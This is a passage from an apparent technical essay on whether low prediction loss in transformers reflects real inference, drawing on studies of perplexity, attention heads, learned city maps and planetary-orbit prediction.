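An average can even hide a confident mistake. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove this for transformers that read a string of bits and must then repeat it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the model can copy a certain pattern, such as a string of zeros, correctly and confidently at any length.
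2. Change one bit of the string. An earlier theorem covers transformers with most of the position encodings in common use. It implies that changing a small enough share of the input, while keeping its length and last symbol the same, barely changes the output probabilities.
3. If the string is long enough, the model therefore still answers with the original string and gets the changed bit wrong.
4. The loss on that bit has an upper limit, because the proof assumes that the software keeps every probability above some minimum. As the string gets longer, that one loss contributes less and less to the average.

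Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, and the model gives the changed bit a probability of one in a million and every other bit 0.999. The average loss is 0.015 nats, a perplexity of 1.015, even though the model gets the changed bit wrong. With 100,000 bits, the average loss is 0.0011 nats, compared with 0.0010 on a string the model copies correctly. Training usually minimises the same kind of average, so it also provides very little pressure to correct the mistake.

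Veličković and colleagues saw this pattern in a small transformer and, with more noise, in the language model Gemma 3 4B. As the strings grew longer, the loss on a string of zeros and the loss on the same string ending in a 1 converged, while the models became very unlikely to copy the final 1.

The proof depends mainly on averaging, and Veličković and colleagues note that LongPPL would not necessarily have this problem. They argue, however, that perplexity also has a problem on single predictions. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right with frequency $a$ and always gives its chosen answer a probability of $1-\gamma$. Its loss is

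$$L=-a\ln(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model that is right 70% of the time and 70% confident has a loss of 0.61 nats. A model that is right 80% of the time but 99% confident has a loss of 0.93. At that confidence, the second model would have to be right 87% of the time to match the first model's loss.

A model that is 99% confident and right 80% of the time has drawn a stronger conclusion than its evidence supports, which an ideal predictor would not do. Its higher loss reflects this mistake, even though it answers more questions correctly than a model with lower loss. Such cases therefore count against the inference view less than they might seem to.

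Lower loss can be a misleading guide to accuracy when inputs are longer than those used in training. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a version every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, loss and a standard accuracy score had a correlation of −0.94 across these versions. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so versions with lower loss tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate version had one of the highest losses.

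### Heads for copying and heads for tasks

A model's gain from context within a text may also not reflect how well it can infer a task from examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact representation of a task. For instance, if a prompt gives several words with their opposites, function-vector heads would represent the task of finding opposites.

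To find them, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that these no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. They scored each head by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct answer.

They removed heads from 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters by fixing each head's output at its average over the tasks. Because heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, they did not remove any head in the top 2% on both. They tested the models on 19 tasks with 10 worked examples each, and measured the token-loss difference on ordinary text.

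In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads substantially lowered accuracy on the tasks, while removing induction heads lowered it about as little as removing random heads did. But in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind affected the token-loss difference little more than removing random heads did.

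The components that lower loss between the 50th token and the 500th are therefore partly different from those that let a model learn a task from examples. This would help explain how larger models can improve at such tasks while the difference in loss between the two tokens stays constant. It also agrees with the masked-loss experiment, in which a model that copied poorly still learned the tasks.

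However, the token-loss difference changes only when removing a head affects the loss at the two positions unequally. If removing a head raised the loss by 0.1 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference would stay the same, even though the head helped prediction. Accuracy and loss also have different scales, so the results do not show how much function-vector heads lower the loss on the answers.

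Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy with induction heads may also help a model develop the more abstract mechanism of function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, while no heads changed in the other direction. If copying does help in this way, an early fall in loss due to copying could come from a step towards inference, but it would not be evidence that the model already infers.

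### Legal turns and an incoherent map

A stronger objection to the inference view is that a model can predict almost perfectly and still represent the source wrongly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, which hold 1,000 each, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven encodes nothing about the board, yet it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its loss also equals the ideal predictor's until the first column fills up.

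Vafa and colleagues tested trained models using routes through Manhattan, based on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southeast". They trained transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes with varied street lengths, or on random routes. After training, the most likely next turn was legal almost 100% of the time in all three cases.

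Their compression test takes pairs of routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. A model that tracks location correctly should allow the same continuations after both routes. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 0.01. Each pair scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both routes and 0 if it doesn't, and the model's score is the average over pairs. A model with the correct map therefore scores 1.

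Vafa and colleagues also forced models to take detours. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later tested how many intersections they could identify from the activations of the same kinds of model.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with random detours on 1% of turns | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 69% | 12.7% |
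| Shortest, varied lengths | 0.05 | 52% | 17.1% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99.6% |

Even the model trained on random routes completed only 51% of its routes validly when Vafa and colleagues replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. They also drew the map implied by its routes, which included streets with impossible directions. As a control, they added random errors at the same rate to correct routes, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

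Beckmann and colleagues dispute this for the model trained on random routes. They found a direction in its activations for almost every intersection and tested whether the model used these directions. In 200 cases, they changed the activations to represent a different intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the correct turn from the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. This is direct evidence that the model had a map and used it.

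According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model has a good map but makes mistakes when it loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, so a weak signal for the current position can activate the wrong intersection. This happens mostly on unfamiliar routes. Training routes typically started 9 moves from their destination, while the routes used to draw the map started a median of 32 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the signal for the correct position, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

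These improvements leave many failures unexplained. The reply also supports the original criticism of the models trained on shortest routes, since most of their intersections were hard to identify. Vafa and colleagues had used a different kind of probe, which identified the correct intersection in 91% of examples even for the shortest-route model. The results may differ partly because of the probes, and partly because an average over examples gives more weight to busy intersections, so a model could score well while representing many quiet ones poorly.

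*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that model design also matters, since adding layers substantially improved results on this benchmark while widening the model hardly helped. The paper also changed the test routes so that a failure to plan further ahead than in training would not be mistaken for a wrong map.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether accurate prediction leads a model to the laws behind its data. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, which means that its typical error was less than 1% of the spread in positions.

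They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the correct answer for 1% of the points in our solar system, but it predicted the other points poorly. After training it on the size of the force in 10,000 systems, they used a program to search for formulas that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

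The comparison is not entirely fair, because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around the same star. A model could therefore predict both orbits perfectly without knowing either planet's mass, and so without knowing the force on it. But this can't explain the whole failure, because a model that had inferred everything it could from the orbits should still predict a force that falls with the square of the distance.

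The experiment also tests for more than in-context inference. To predict a new solar system, the model must infer the shape and timing of each orbit from earlier positions, and these are hidden facts about the sequence. It doesn't need to know what causes the orbits, since Kepler could predict them from their geometry before Newton explained them. The result is therefore evidence against Sutskever's broader claim that good prediction leads a model to represent the process that produced its data, but not evidence that the model failed to infer the facts it needed for prediction.

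Vafa and colleagues suggest that models may group together situations that allow the same next tokens. They trained a model on the board game Othello, then trained it further to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. When it got the board wrong, its board often still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. In new tasks, models also tended to treat different boards more alike if they allowed the same moves.

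Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations. They argue that this grouping is compatible with a good map and even makes the map more reliable, because a model that confuses two such intersections will still choose a legal turn. In the training run they followed, a smaller model learned most of the information needed to choose a legal next turn before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart.
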